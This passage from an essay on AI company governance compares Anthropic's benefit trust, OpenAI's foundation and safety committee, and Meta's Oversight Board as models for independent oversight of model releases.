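The effect of the shareholder vote depends on who takes part. If the Class F share counts, its 50.1% is already a majority and the second condition is a formality. In Thezvi's reading, the founders need employees' support to overrule the trust, which suggests that the founders' share alone is not enough. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so staff who plan to give their wealth away have more say, although their pledges also lose value when the share price falls.

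### Counting the votes on a delayed model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model. The directors elected by the trust want to test it for three more months before releasing it, but the other three directors want to release it now.

The disagreement might never reach a board vote. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board make such decisions. If management can release a model on its own authority, directors who want a delay have to learn about the problem in time and put it on the agenda.

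If they do, the result depends on the seventh seat:

| State of the board | For delay | For release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth trust seat empty | 3 | 3 | Chief executive breaks the tie |
| Seat filled by someone who favours delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Seat filled by someone who favours release | 3 | 4 | Release |

The first row relies on the company's charter as of early October, which loops expected Anthropic to amend again before the listing. Under that charter, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest in the matter. Owning shares, as he and most of the other directors do, presumably doesn't count as a conflict. If so, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would decide a tied vote on whether to delay a model.

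A condition on the fourth seat would matter most in the third row. If the trust could fill that seat only with somebody the founders' side also accepted, a compromise candidate would hold the deciding vote. That director might still vote for the delay the trust wanted over the release the founders wanted, but neither side could count on the vote.

If four directors vote for a delay, the chief executive is supposed to comply, and the board can replace him if he refuses. The trust can't dismiss him or any other employee, even after it has appointed a majority of the board, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in December 2023. It can influence the company only through the directors. It can generally remove a director whose vote it disagrees with, but by then the model may be public.

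The founders could respond by moving to dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described this possibility to NPR, saying that in a fight over whether to wait a couple of months for extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralize their control rights. Employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity at the listing, so a long delay would cost many of them money. All seven founders would have to agree to dissolve the trust, and they might well not. Still, trustees who know that it can be dissolved have a reason to avoid some disputes, and may give way in one that they would have won on a vote.

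No such fight is publicly known to have happened at Anthropic. The nearest thing to a test is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026 because it could find and exploit software flaws. A model of the same class, with added safeguards, went on general sale on June 9. Stavros Gadinis, who studies corporate law at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust had helped them hold Mythos back, but that they had felt they were leading the field at the time. The episode shows that Anthropic could delay a model when the founders and the trust agreed, but a trust matters most when they disagree and when a competitor is ahead.

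### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had stronger rights than Anthropic's trustees, and used them. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business. Its directors had no duty to make money for investors, and investors had no legal means of overruling them. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Altman had helped to design this structure so that the company could build powerful AI without being driven by the market.

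On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No one successfully challenged its right to dismiss him. But OpenAI was valued at more than $80 billion, its staff held valuable equity, and the dismissal seemed likely to destroy much of that value. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft and the venture capital funds pressed for Altman's return. Within five days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

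Legal control of a company gives a board little power if the staff can leave. After dismissing one person, the directors could not make hundreds of others stay. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company with few people to run it, while the same researchers built the same models at Microsoft without such a board overseeing them.

The episode's lessons for safety oversight depend partly on why the board acted. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about AI safety, according to Stokel-Walker. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it. If the review is right, the crisis tested whether a board can defy people with a financial stake in the company, which would also be an issue in a safety dispute,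 but it did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model.

Dismissing a popular chief executive is also one of the most drastic things a board can do. Employees who would resign over that might tolerate a two-month delay, particularly if the board published the test results behind it. The directors in 2023 gave the public one sentence about candour, so wavering employees had very little reason to side with them. A safety committee with a narrower power and a specific finding would have a better chance of keeping employees' support.

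Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not, and Anthropic's trust does lack the power to dismiss anyone. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening. Employees also now have more formal influence at Anthropic than they had at OpenAI, where staff got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees hold a special class of shares with its own votes.

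### What OpenAI agreed with the states

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. State attorneys general oversee charities in the United States, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the result protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business.

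The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, contains the terms on which the state agreed not to object. Only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the business's directors, and it can also remove them. The business needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create new shares that carry votes on directors. These rights last as long as the foundation keeps its special shares, and only the foundation's board can give them up.

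The memorandum also requires the directors of OpenAI's business to decide safety and security questions by the mission alone, without considering shareholders' gains or losses or anything else. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have to balance returns against safety. In the earlier invented example, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $200 million cost of waiting.

A determined director could get around this rule. The mission is to ensure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and someone could argue in good faith that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that this requires revenue. The rule also covers only safety and security issues, and the directors would often decide whether a question counts as a safety issue or a commercial one. It still has some value, because a director who openly cited the share price as a reason to release a risky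 model would be breaking the company's charter.

The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board has the power to stop a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chaired it when the restructuring took effect. The committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a model, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Without that authority, it could not intervene if management set the thresholds too high.

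OpenAI also promised a contract between the foundation and the business that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's safety decisions. Day to day, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but it needs enough information early enough to see a reason to do so.

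The memorandum deals with this partly through its rules for the chair, who may not be a director of the business but can attend all its board and committee meetings. The chair receives everything the directors regularly see, plus any additional safety information they are given. This is a lot of access for an overseer, but it doesn't include a right to commission tests or question staff without going through management, so the committee may still have to start from the company's own estimate of a risk.

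Senior people from the business must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. The foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its special shares. The state can hire experts to review these transactions at the foundation's expense. The foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. A court in San Francisco settles disputes about the agreement.

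These are mostly rights to be informed. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a vote on any model or a veto over a change of mission, though 21 days' notice is long enough to prepare a lawsuit. No comparable outsider oversees Anthropic's trust. The trust holds no charitable assets that a state must protect, and loops notes that it does not have to make any public filings about its governing agreement.

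### Directors who sit on both boards

Fortune (2026) reported in June that nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the board of the business. The foundation has the right to dismiss the business's directors, but people who hold both posts would have to dismiss themselves. For example, if seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the business's board and approved a risky release, they would be unlikely to use the foundation's power to remove themselves for it.

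Overlap helps the foundation because directors who sit on both boards know what the business is planning. A foundation board of outsiders would depend on what managers chose to tell it. OpenAI has promised to address the divided loyalty with yearly training on the duties directors owe to each board. Aprill doubts that people in this position can ignore the money, and told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's own 26% stake in the business makes the money harder to ignore.

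Keeping some directors off the business's board does more than training can. The memorandum required the committee's chair to stay off that board from the start, and at least one other director to do so within a year. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a director. He is an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He attends the business's board meetings as an observer without a vote.

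The appointment gave the foundation a second director, after Kolter, who sees the business's plans without having approved them. It also added someone who has spent a career on the technical problem, which would help the committee question management's estimates. It is less clear whether the appointment fulfils OpenAI's promise. The memorandum refers to a "current" director who would serve only on the foundation's board, and Christiano was not a director in October 2025. Taken literally, the clause required an existing director to leave the business's board. If its purpose was to add a second independent voice, Christiano's appointment satisfies it. The two directors are still a small minority on the foundation's board, where most members also sit on the business's board, and they can be outvoted on anything the full board decides.

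Only the committee's chair has to stay off the business's board, so the other members may have a commercial reason to favour the releases they review. Because it is a committee of the foundation's board, that board can also change its powers if it notifies California first.

There is no public record here of the committee halting a model, and the memorandum would not necessarily create one. OpenAI must report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year, but it has no specific duty to disclose what the committee reviewed, what it asked for or whether management objected. Outsiders therefore couldn't distinguish a committee that obtained better safeguards for every model from one that approved everything. Aprill complains more broadly that it's hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to disclose so little. Publishing the number of releases reviewed, delayed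 and changed, without technical details, would partly address this complaint and give attackers nothing useful.

### The argument over insulation from shareholders

The case for these arrangements starts with shareholders' power over a normal board. Shareholders elect the directors, often pay them in stock and can replace them when profits disappoint. Tallarita expects investors in a listed Anthropic to put pressure on it whenever a safety decision hurts the share price. If they cannot replace the board, they can still sell their shares or complain, but the company can wait out both. Anthropic told investors plainly that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, so they cannot claim to have been misled.

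Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, accept that powerful AI could threaten humanity and that governments struggle to regulate it quickly. They object to relying on guardians, their term for self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Shareholders can judge a director by profits, but there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity, so no pay scheme can reward guardians for pursuing it well, and nobody can remove them if they pursue it badly. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may damage both the investors and the mission by doing too much, in addition to the usual worry that they will do too little.

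The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their differences in private. In July 2021 the board, which wanted to end sales of the ice cream by its Israeli licensee, announced against Unilever's wishes that it would not renew the licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold Unilever securities. The board's decision helped lead Unilever in 2022 to give the Israeli company everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream in perpetuity.

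Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes and lost most of their own seats, and many of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left. Jan Leike, who had led safety work there, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and then joined Anthropic.

The pattern rests on two companies, and both cases can be read another way. The Ben & Jerry's directors controlled the social mission, but Unilever controlled operations and finance, so it could reverse their decision. OpenAI's directors had full legal control but not the loyalty of the staff. In each case the guardians began a dispute they lacked the power to win, which could support giving guardians more power as easily as giving them less. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, but the boycott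 may not have been the only cause. The paper discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

Fried and Reiter's strongest point is that if only one or two companies have guardians, others will take the business those companies turn down, and the public will gain little from the restraint. This is more a reason to require guardians by law, or to coordinate, than to abolish the few that exist. Fried and Reiter doubt that many companies will install fully protected guardians voluntarily.

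They treat Anthropic's mechanism for ending the trust as a "kill switch" that limits the harm guardians can do to investors, and acknowledge that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. They wrote this in May 2026, before the listing terms. A switch that only the founders and shareholders together can use protects investors less than one that shareholders can use alone. It still weakens the trust, because the guardians would be resisting the founders in a dispute over a release.

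#### Secrecy, founders and trustees

Much of this argument concerns documents that outsiders had not seen. In October 2026, neither the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust nor a related agreement on how it votes was public. loops called for both to be published and noted that the second could commit the trust to choosing directors in a particular way. Earlier, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had suggested that the relevant document might make it obvious to any reader that the trust had no real power. The founders' new role in dissolving the trust makes that suspicion less extreme than it sounds. Trade secrets can't explain why the agreements were not published, because the rules for appointing a director reveal nothing about how to build a model.

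The founders also had influence well before the listing, because they helped choose the first trustees. Those trustees and their successors have chosen every trustee since. Frazier called the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character, and thought the founders' role might either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules normally reserve that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. The trust's control, which was meant to check management, has therefore allowed an executive to serve on the committee.

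Defenders can reply that seven founders with equal votes are safer than one, and that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. NDTV's opinion piece *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* questions the first claim, because a close-knit group that shares a strong belief in its own mission may rarely disagree. The pledge reduces what the founders gain personally from a higher share price. But a founder who gives away 80% of $20 billion still keeps $4 billion, and may also care a great deal about how much there is to give away.

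Trustees who choose one another raise the opposite concern, that no one can correct them. Their one-year terms may also discourage dissent within the trust. Thezvi objects instead that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four members in October were distinguished in health, security, economics and physics, and none had made a career of AI safety. They can probably tell when managers are being evasive, but would find it harder to judge whether a risk estimated at 1% is really 1%, and would need someone outside the company to tell them.

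OpenAI's arrangement partly addresses the accountability problem, because an elected attorney general can question the foundation about its conduct and take it to court. But Fried told Fortune that the foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, and that a structure has to work even under less agreeable successors. The attorney general is also a politician in a state that wants to keep a large employer. The memorandum records OpenAI's thousands of jobs in California and its promise to keep its headquarters there.

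## Outside boards that rule on company decisions: Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has far less power over its company than Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee have over theirs, but it works largely in public, while they do most of their work in private. The board can order Meta to take down or restore a particular post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and it publishes its reasons, but it cannot appoint a director or stop a product launch.

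Meta, then called Facebook, created the Board during a crisis. In 2018 the company was dealing with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' personal data, and critics partly blamed its carelessness for the massacres of Rohingya people in Myanmar. That year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he would set up an outside body to rule on disputed posts. Klonick, a law professor who watched from inside the company as Facebook set up the Board, thinks Zuckerberg had very little to lose by then (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026, *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*). The Board started work in 2020.

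The Board had 20 members in July 2026, according to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). They ask whether Meta applied its published rules correctly to a post, and then whether those rules respect international human rights law. A rule can breach that law if, for example, users had no fair notice of it or the restriction is out of proportion to the harm. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer on the Board, compares this to a court's review of a statute.

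### From a user's report to a ruling

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The audio was slightly out of sync with her face, and the Oversight Board later concluded that the video was probably made with AI. According to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the councillor and one other person reported it for bullying. Meta's systems did not prioritize the reports, so no human reviewed the video. Both people appealed to Meta, and again no human reviewed it. The person who had reported it alongside the councillor then appealed to the Board.

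The Board takes very few of the appeals it receives, but it took this one. When it raised the case with Meta, the company decided that the video broke no rules and did not need an AI label. PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026) reports that Meta decided this because none of its "trusted partner" organisations had flagged the video and it did not appear to interfere with an election. A panel of five members considers a standard case like this, and a majority of the whole Board must approve the panel's draft.

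The ruling came out on September 17, 2026, and went against Meta. Most members found the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. Meta had argued that it accused only some refugees. A minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions instead, and that such political speech deserved more protection.

The members also considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. Most would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. Some preferred a milder label, and others wanted Meta to remove the video anyway, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice. Readers can therefore follow the disagreement and judge the arguments, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this for its safety committee's decisions.

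Meta had to remove the video and had 60 days, until mid-November, to respond to the nine non-binding recommendations that came with the ruling. The Board wanted Meta to show high-risk AI posts to fewer people, put warning screens on some of those posts and punish repeat offenders more heavily. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*, reports that the Board also asked Meta to prioritise AI content when users report it.

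By the time of the ruling, the video had been up for about ten months, and the album containing it had more than 5,000 views. Removing the video that late did little for the councillor, who had described the copying of her voice as "quite traumatic".

An earlier case followed a similar course. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook user posted a fake video of destroyed buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, and it drew more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* records that six users reported the video nine times, but no report reached a human reviewer. One of Meta's automated classifiers sent it to outside fact-checkers, but they did not rate it. According to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), the Board selected the case on November 18. It ruled the following March, almost nine months after the war ended, that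 the video needed a high-risk label.

In both cases, much of the problem was how Meta decides which reports a human will read. The Board can issue a binding order about a single video, but it can only recommend changes to how Meta sorts reports.

### Who chooses the members and who pays them

Meta chose many of the Board's first members. One of them writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that the Board now recruits its own members but still has too many lawyers and too few people from outside North America and Europe. Yoshino recalls that he kept asking, over about a dozen rounds of interviews, whether the Board's decisions were binding, because he did not want to be a "heat shield" for Meta.

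Meta cannot dismiss members for rulings it dislikes, according to the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* This puts members in a stronger position than an evaluator who needs next year's contract. Meta can still pressure the Board as a whole in other ways, most obviously through money.

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back what it has paid in. It is also the trust's only contributor. Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* puts its payments at more than $280 million. Dividing that by 200 decisions gives $1.4 million each, but this overstates the cost of a ruling because the money also pays for the recommendations and future work.

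The trust does not protect money that Meta has yet to pay. Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had committed enough to fund the Board through 2028. Engadget reported in spring 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Meta had paid only half of the money for 2028 while the two sides discussed the Board's future. Meta said that nothing had changed. Even if Meta pays in full, the Board will have to negotiate for more money within a few years with the company whose decisions it reviews, possibly while a controversial case is pending.

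### Orders that Meta obeys and advice that it weighs

By mid-2026 the Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions, and Yoshino says Meta has obeyed every one. The hardest was probably an order to remove a speech by Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, which the Board considered an incitement to violence against his opponents. Meta had a defensible argument for leaving the speech up, and Board members feared that Hun Sen would expel Facebook from Cambodia or shut down the country's internet, but Meta took it down.

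Few of the other orders seem to have cost Meta much money. In a recent case, Meta removed a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, then restored it after the Board overruled the removal. Yoshino calls many of the cases "knuckleheaded" mistakes that anyone at Meta would have corrected after a proper look. A company's perfect record of obeying inexpensive orders is weak evidence that it would obey one that cost it $200 million.

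Yoshino thinks the Board's recommendations, which deal with the causes of mistakes, have mattered more than its orders. The Board has made over 300 recommendations. After a case about an altered video of Joe Biden, Meta began routinely labelling manipulated media. The co-chairs also credit the Board with a protocol for crises such as wars and riots, and with notices that tell users which rule they broke. Since early 2025, some first-time offenders have been able to complete a short lesson instead of receiving a penalty. The Board made more than 32 recommendations about one programme that let posts by certain high-profile users stay up for days after Meta had identified them as violations.

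Meta has adopted about 75% of the Board's recommendations in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. That count treats a partly accepted recommendation the same as a fully accepted one, and a clearer notice to users the same as a costly change to the ranking of posts. It may also include changes Meta had already planned. Adopting a recommendation also doesn't guarantee that Meta will carry it out fully. Meta accepted the idea of labelling AI content, but some Board members in the Scottish case still thought that it labelled very little.

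The people who report on Meta's progress also have a stake in it. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) writes for Meta about the company's progress on the 326 recommendations it had answered by December 2025. A Board committee publishes its own assessment, but a high adoption rate makes the Board look effective. The random back-checks in the Gujarat experiment suggest a better method. An outside team could randomly select 30 recommendations reported as adopted and test whether Meta's systems now behave as promised. For many of them, the team would need data that only Meta has.

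Critics more often object that the Board hears too few cases. Users have sent it millions of requests, and Klonick guesses that it takes perhaps one in 100,000. Klonick considers the criticism misguided, since many of the appeals concern plain errors that Meta is willing to correct. This is a reasonable defence of a body that picks cases to set precedents, but not of a complaints service. The users in the Scottish case had already tried Meta's complaints service without reaching a human.

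Klonick also reports that senior people at Meta who once tried to kill the Board now value it, partly because it does difficult thinking for the company's policy team. Their approval could mean either that the Board gives good advice or that it has become comfortable for the company.

### The policy changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax rules that had protected immigrants and LGBT people. He reportedly consulted only a handful of people at Meta and did not consult the Board, although Meta had sometimes asked it for advice on major policy changes. One of the Board's co-chairs said the announcement came as a surprise.

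The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a group of more than 250 rights advocates, fact-checkers and other organisations, then asked the whole Board to resign. In a letter quoted in Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*, the coalition called the Board a curtain that hides Meta's disregard for human rights and said that it "has no real power". Members of Congress called the Board toothless. The Board stayed on, and its co-chairs replied that they were studying how the changes affected current cases and would keep issuing binding decisions, along with recommendations that Meta had to answer.

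The critics were right about the limits of the Board's power. Meta writes the rules that the Board applies. If Meta relaxes a rule, the Board can object on human rights grounds but can only recommend that Meta restore it. Meta had promised to obey the Board's rulings on posts and to answer its recommendations. It could keep both promises and still make its largest moderation change in years without asking the Board.

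It is less clear that resignation would have helped. OpenAI's employees could force Sam Altman's return because the company needed them, but Meta can run Facebook without the Oversight Board. A mass resignation would have embarrassed Meta for a while, and then nobody would have been left to order the removal of the councillor's video. But if members stay whatever happens, Meta has little reason to consult them next time. They might have done better to say publicly which decisions Meta had to bring to them, and to threaten to resign the next time it failed to do so.

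Yoshino also raises the possible objection that a respectable board protects the company from regulation. He sees no evidence that the Board has done so and says it did not slow the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law regulating large online platforms. But one law in Europe does not show that the Board had no effect on legislators elsewhere.

Meta was replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections and other users rate them. In November 2025, ten months after announcing the change for the United States, it did consult the Board on extending the system to other countries. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board replied in March 2026. The Board did not tell Meta to stop, but advised it to exclude or hold back in countries with repressive governments or armed conflicts,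 and to hold back in places about to hold major elections. It also doubted that the system could be Meta's main defence against falsehoods, because notes appear late and too few reach users. In September 2026 Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, and the Oversight Board (2026) issued a public statement in response.

### Meta's hold over the Board's future

In March 2026 Meta announced that more advanced AI models would take over more of its content moderation, and it planned to employ fewer human moderators. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues accept in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that this could reduce mistaken removals and help users who write in less common languages. They also warn that such models still struggle with sarcasm and coded language, and ask Meta to publish its test results. The Board offered to assess the new systems itself.

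By then the Board also wanted to work for AI companies, which would require changes to its governing documents that Meta had to approve. Talks began in autumn 2025, and by the following spring Meta had not agreed. Meta had readily approved an earlier change that allowed the trust to fund a new body for settling moderation disputes in Europe.

Meta has an understandable reason to hesitate this time, since Board members have spent years in confidential briefings about its systems and would be advising companies it now competes with. But an overseer that needs a company's permission to find other clients cannot easily reduce its dependence on that company, even with irrevocable funding and secure terms.

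In July 2026 the Board questioned ten AI models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to see whether they restricted political speech. It needed no other company's consent, since anyone can test a released model, but the companies had no duty to reply. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

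### The case for a similar board at AI companies

Several Oversight Board members argued during 2026 that AI companies should accept a body like theirs. They have an interest in this, because new clients would bring the Board influence and money from outside Meta. Suzanne Nossel, a member who had argued that Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models needed outside oversight, told Engadget that this was not a direct pitch to Anthropic. Some people outside the Board hold similar views. A former OpenAI researcher named it as an example of the independent governance that AI needs, and Schuett and colleagues had cited it in 2023 as an ethics board whose decisions are binding.

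*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, July 2026) sets three conditions for effective oversight. First, the overseers must be independent and drawn from many parts of the world, control their own membership, and have money that the company cannot take back. Second, they must apply standards that the company cannot change at its convenience. Third, the public must be able to see what the overseers decide, how they decide it and how the company responds. Yoshino and Lemos want members to serve fixed, staggered terms and the company to respond publicly even when a decision is only advisory.

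They apply these conditions to Anthropic and call its trust innovative, but object to its secrecy and its trustees' short terms. They cite Nossel's complaint that no one can enforce Claude's principles against Anthropic.

*Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, September 2026) draws on experience at Meta's Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title refers to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. To guard against conflicts of interest in the same way, a company would have to limit its own choices in advance, in a way that it could not undo once a profitable launch was at stake. Meta's own constraints are fairly loose. It cannot recover money already in the trust, but it can decline to add more, and it can rewrite the rules that the Board enforces.

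On October 1 the whole Board addressed the people building AI in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Sina Finance (2026) reported that the letter demanded that any oversight body have diverse members, not operate in isolation and be independent of the companies it oversees. Two days earlier, six companies including Meta had signed the White House accord. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, they agreed that outsiders would assess their safety practices and report to a committee of each company's own directors. Such a committee would not meet the letter's demand for independence.

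#### Why companies have refused

Yoshino approached other technology companies on the Board's behalf and was repeatedly turned away. Some worried that confidential information would reach Meta, and none wanted to give a competitor credit for a good idea. They also had no need to pay, because the Board publishes its opinions and executives elsewhere could learn from them for free. But the Board's orders don't bind these companies, so a company that uses the Board's reasoning only when it likes the conclusion still controls all its own decisions.

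If the Board were starting again, Yoshino would want many companies to pay for it from the beginning. Since companies distrust a body that a rival created, he expects AI companies acting alone would each have a separate board. He also doubts they will act before a disaster forces them to. Klonick heard much the same from people at TikTok and other companies that had considered a board but decided their reputations weren't bad enough to need one.

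### Posts, answers and model releases

Frazier's main reason for doubt was that major decisions about AI systems differ from decisions about posts. A hateful post is often easy to judge, but few people have the knowledge, time and resources to judge a major decision about an AI system.

| | Facebook post | Chatbot's answer | Release of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it in time to object | Many users | Usually one user | Mostly company staff |
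| Who could appeal | Anyone who sees the post | Mainly that user | Hardly anyone outside before launch |
| How the company reverses it | Removes or restores the post | Changes the model's instructions or training | Withdraws the model, if it still controls every copy |
| Cost of obeying | Usually small | Depends on the change | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars |

The Board's method applies best to a chatbot's answers. A user whose political question the chatbot refused to answer could appeal, and a panel could compare the refusal with the company's published principles and with the right to free expression. A ruling would have to apply to a whole class of questions, because correcting one old answer would not help the next user. In the Scottish case a bystander saw the video and appealed, but chatbot conversations are private, so a person whom a chatbot slanders in someone else's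 conversation may never find out.

Outsiders may not know that a model exists before its release, so someone inside the process, such as the company itself, an evaluator or a whistleblower, would have to bring a case about whether to release it. Meta already refers some difficult cases to its Board, but a company with a conflict of interest has a reason not to refer the ones that matter most. The founding member who wrote in Just Security therefore wants an AI board to have a mandate to look for risks before they cause harm, and to include engineers and public health specialists as well as lawyers.

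Such a board would also need to see much more of the company than Meta's Board, which Yoshino describes as having only a keyhole view. That is often enough for a disputed video, which members can watch themselves, but it would not let anyone check whether the chance of an accident is 0.1% or 1%, the difference that decided the outcome in the earlier invented example.

Rulings like the Board's may also come too slowly for AI. The Scottish case took about ten months from posting to ruling, and AI companies release several models in that time. The Board can move faster when it chooses, but a quick ruling on a model would leave less time for the tests it should be based on. It might be more practical for the company to hold the model back until its board had ruled, with a deadline so that the board could not block a launch forever by failing to rule. That would give the board something close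 to a veto, which few companies have agreed to.

Mistakes about releasing AI models are also harder to repair than mistakes about posts. If the Board wrongly orders Meta to remove a post, Meta can restore it, and the loss is usually small. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, though criminals may already have used it, but it cannot recall a model whose files thousands of people have downloaded. Wrongly blocking a useful medical model would keep it from patients.

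Human rights law is a less complete guide here as well. It has a developed test for limits on speech, which must be lawful, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, but no comparable test for how large a chance of catastrophe a company may accept. Yoshino and Lemos would also allow a board to apply the company's own standards if the company had committed to them in advance. But companies can drop such commitments. Anthropic, the founding member, had promised not to train or release models until it had adequate safeguards, and it largely dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief scientist explained that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board could no longer have enforced the old promise, much as Meta's Board could no longer enforce the hate speech rules that Zuckerberg had relaxed.

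Yoshino answers some of this by arguing that the Board's governance principles transfer better than its work on individual rights. Klonick sees Anthropic's trust as a different kind of institution, concerned with humanity's safety and placed where the company makes its money, and Yoshino thinks AI needs both kinds. The two could also be combined. OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release, so it does not need the Board's power over individual decisions, but it could copy the Board's practice of publishing a reasoned decision with the dissenting views and management's reply. Details that would help attackers would have to be left out, and management alone should not decide which ones.

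## Advisory boards that companies may ignore

A company can release a product that its advisory board told it to hold back. The board's members may still have some influence, because they may know things that the company's staff don't. If they can publish their advice, journalists, customers and legislators can compare it with what the company later does. Members can also make their advice harder to ignore by criticising the company in public or resigning.

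Companies accept expert knowledge most readily. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes how the company consulted specialists about parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI could follow this advice without giving up much, and both sides wanted the messages to work. A company would find it much harder to follow advice to give up a profitable product.

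A board can make a company less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do it, which is dangerous if the board's members have time only for a quick check.

### Five boards compared

Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and closed it a week later, after strong objections to some of the members. An advisory board's influence depends mostly on its members' standing, so a poor choice of members can end it before it gives any advice. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, writing in Just Security, recommends open nominations, which might have revealed the objections before Google committed itself.

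DeepMind Health, the medical unit of the AI company DeepMind, gave its panel of Independent Reviewers a budget and let them publish yearly reports. With its own budget, a panel can pay for inquiries that the company would not choose to make. But the panel was attached to the unit and ended when the unit moved into Google. A reorganisation can therefore end oversight without the company rejecting the reviewers' advice or dismissing them.

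The other three boards lasted long enough to give advice that their companies did not want.

| Board | Mandate | Access | Right to publish | What the company did | How it ended |
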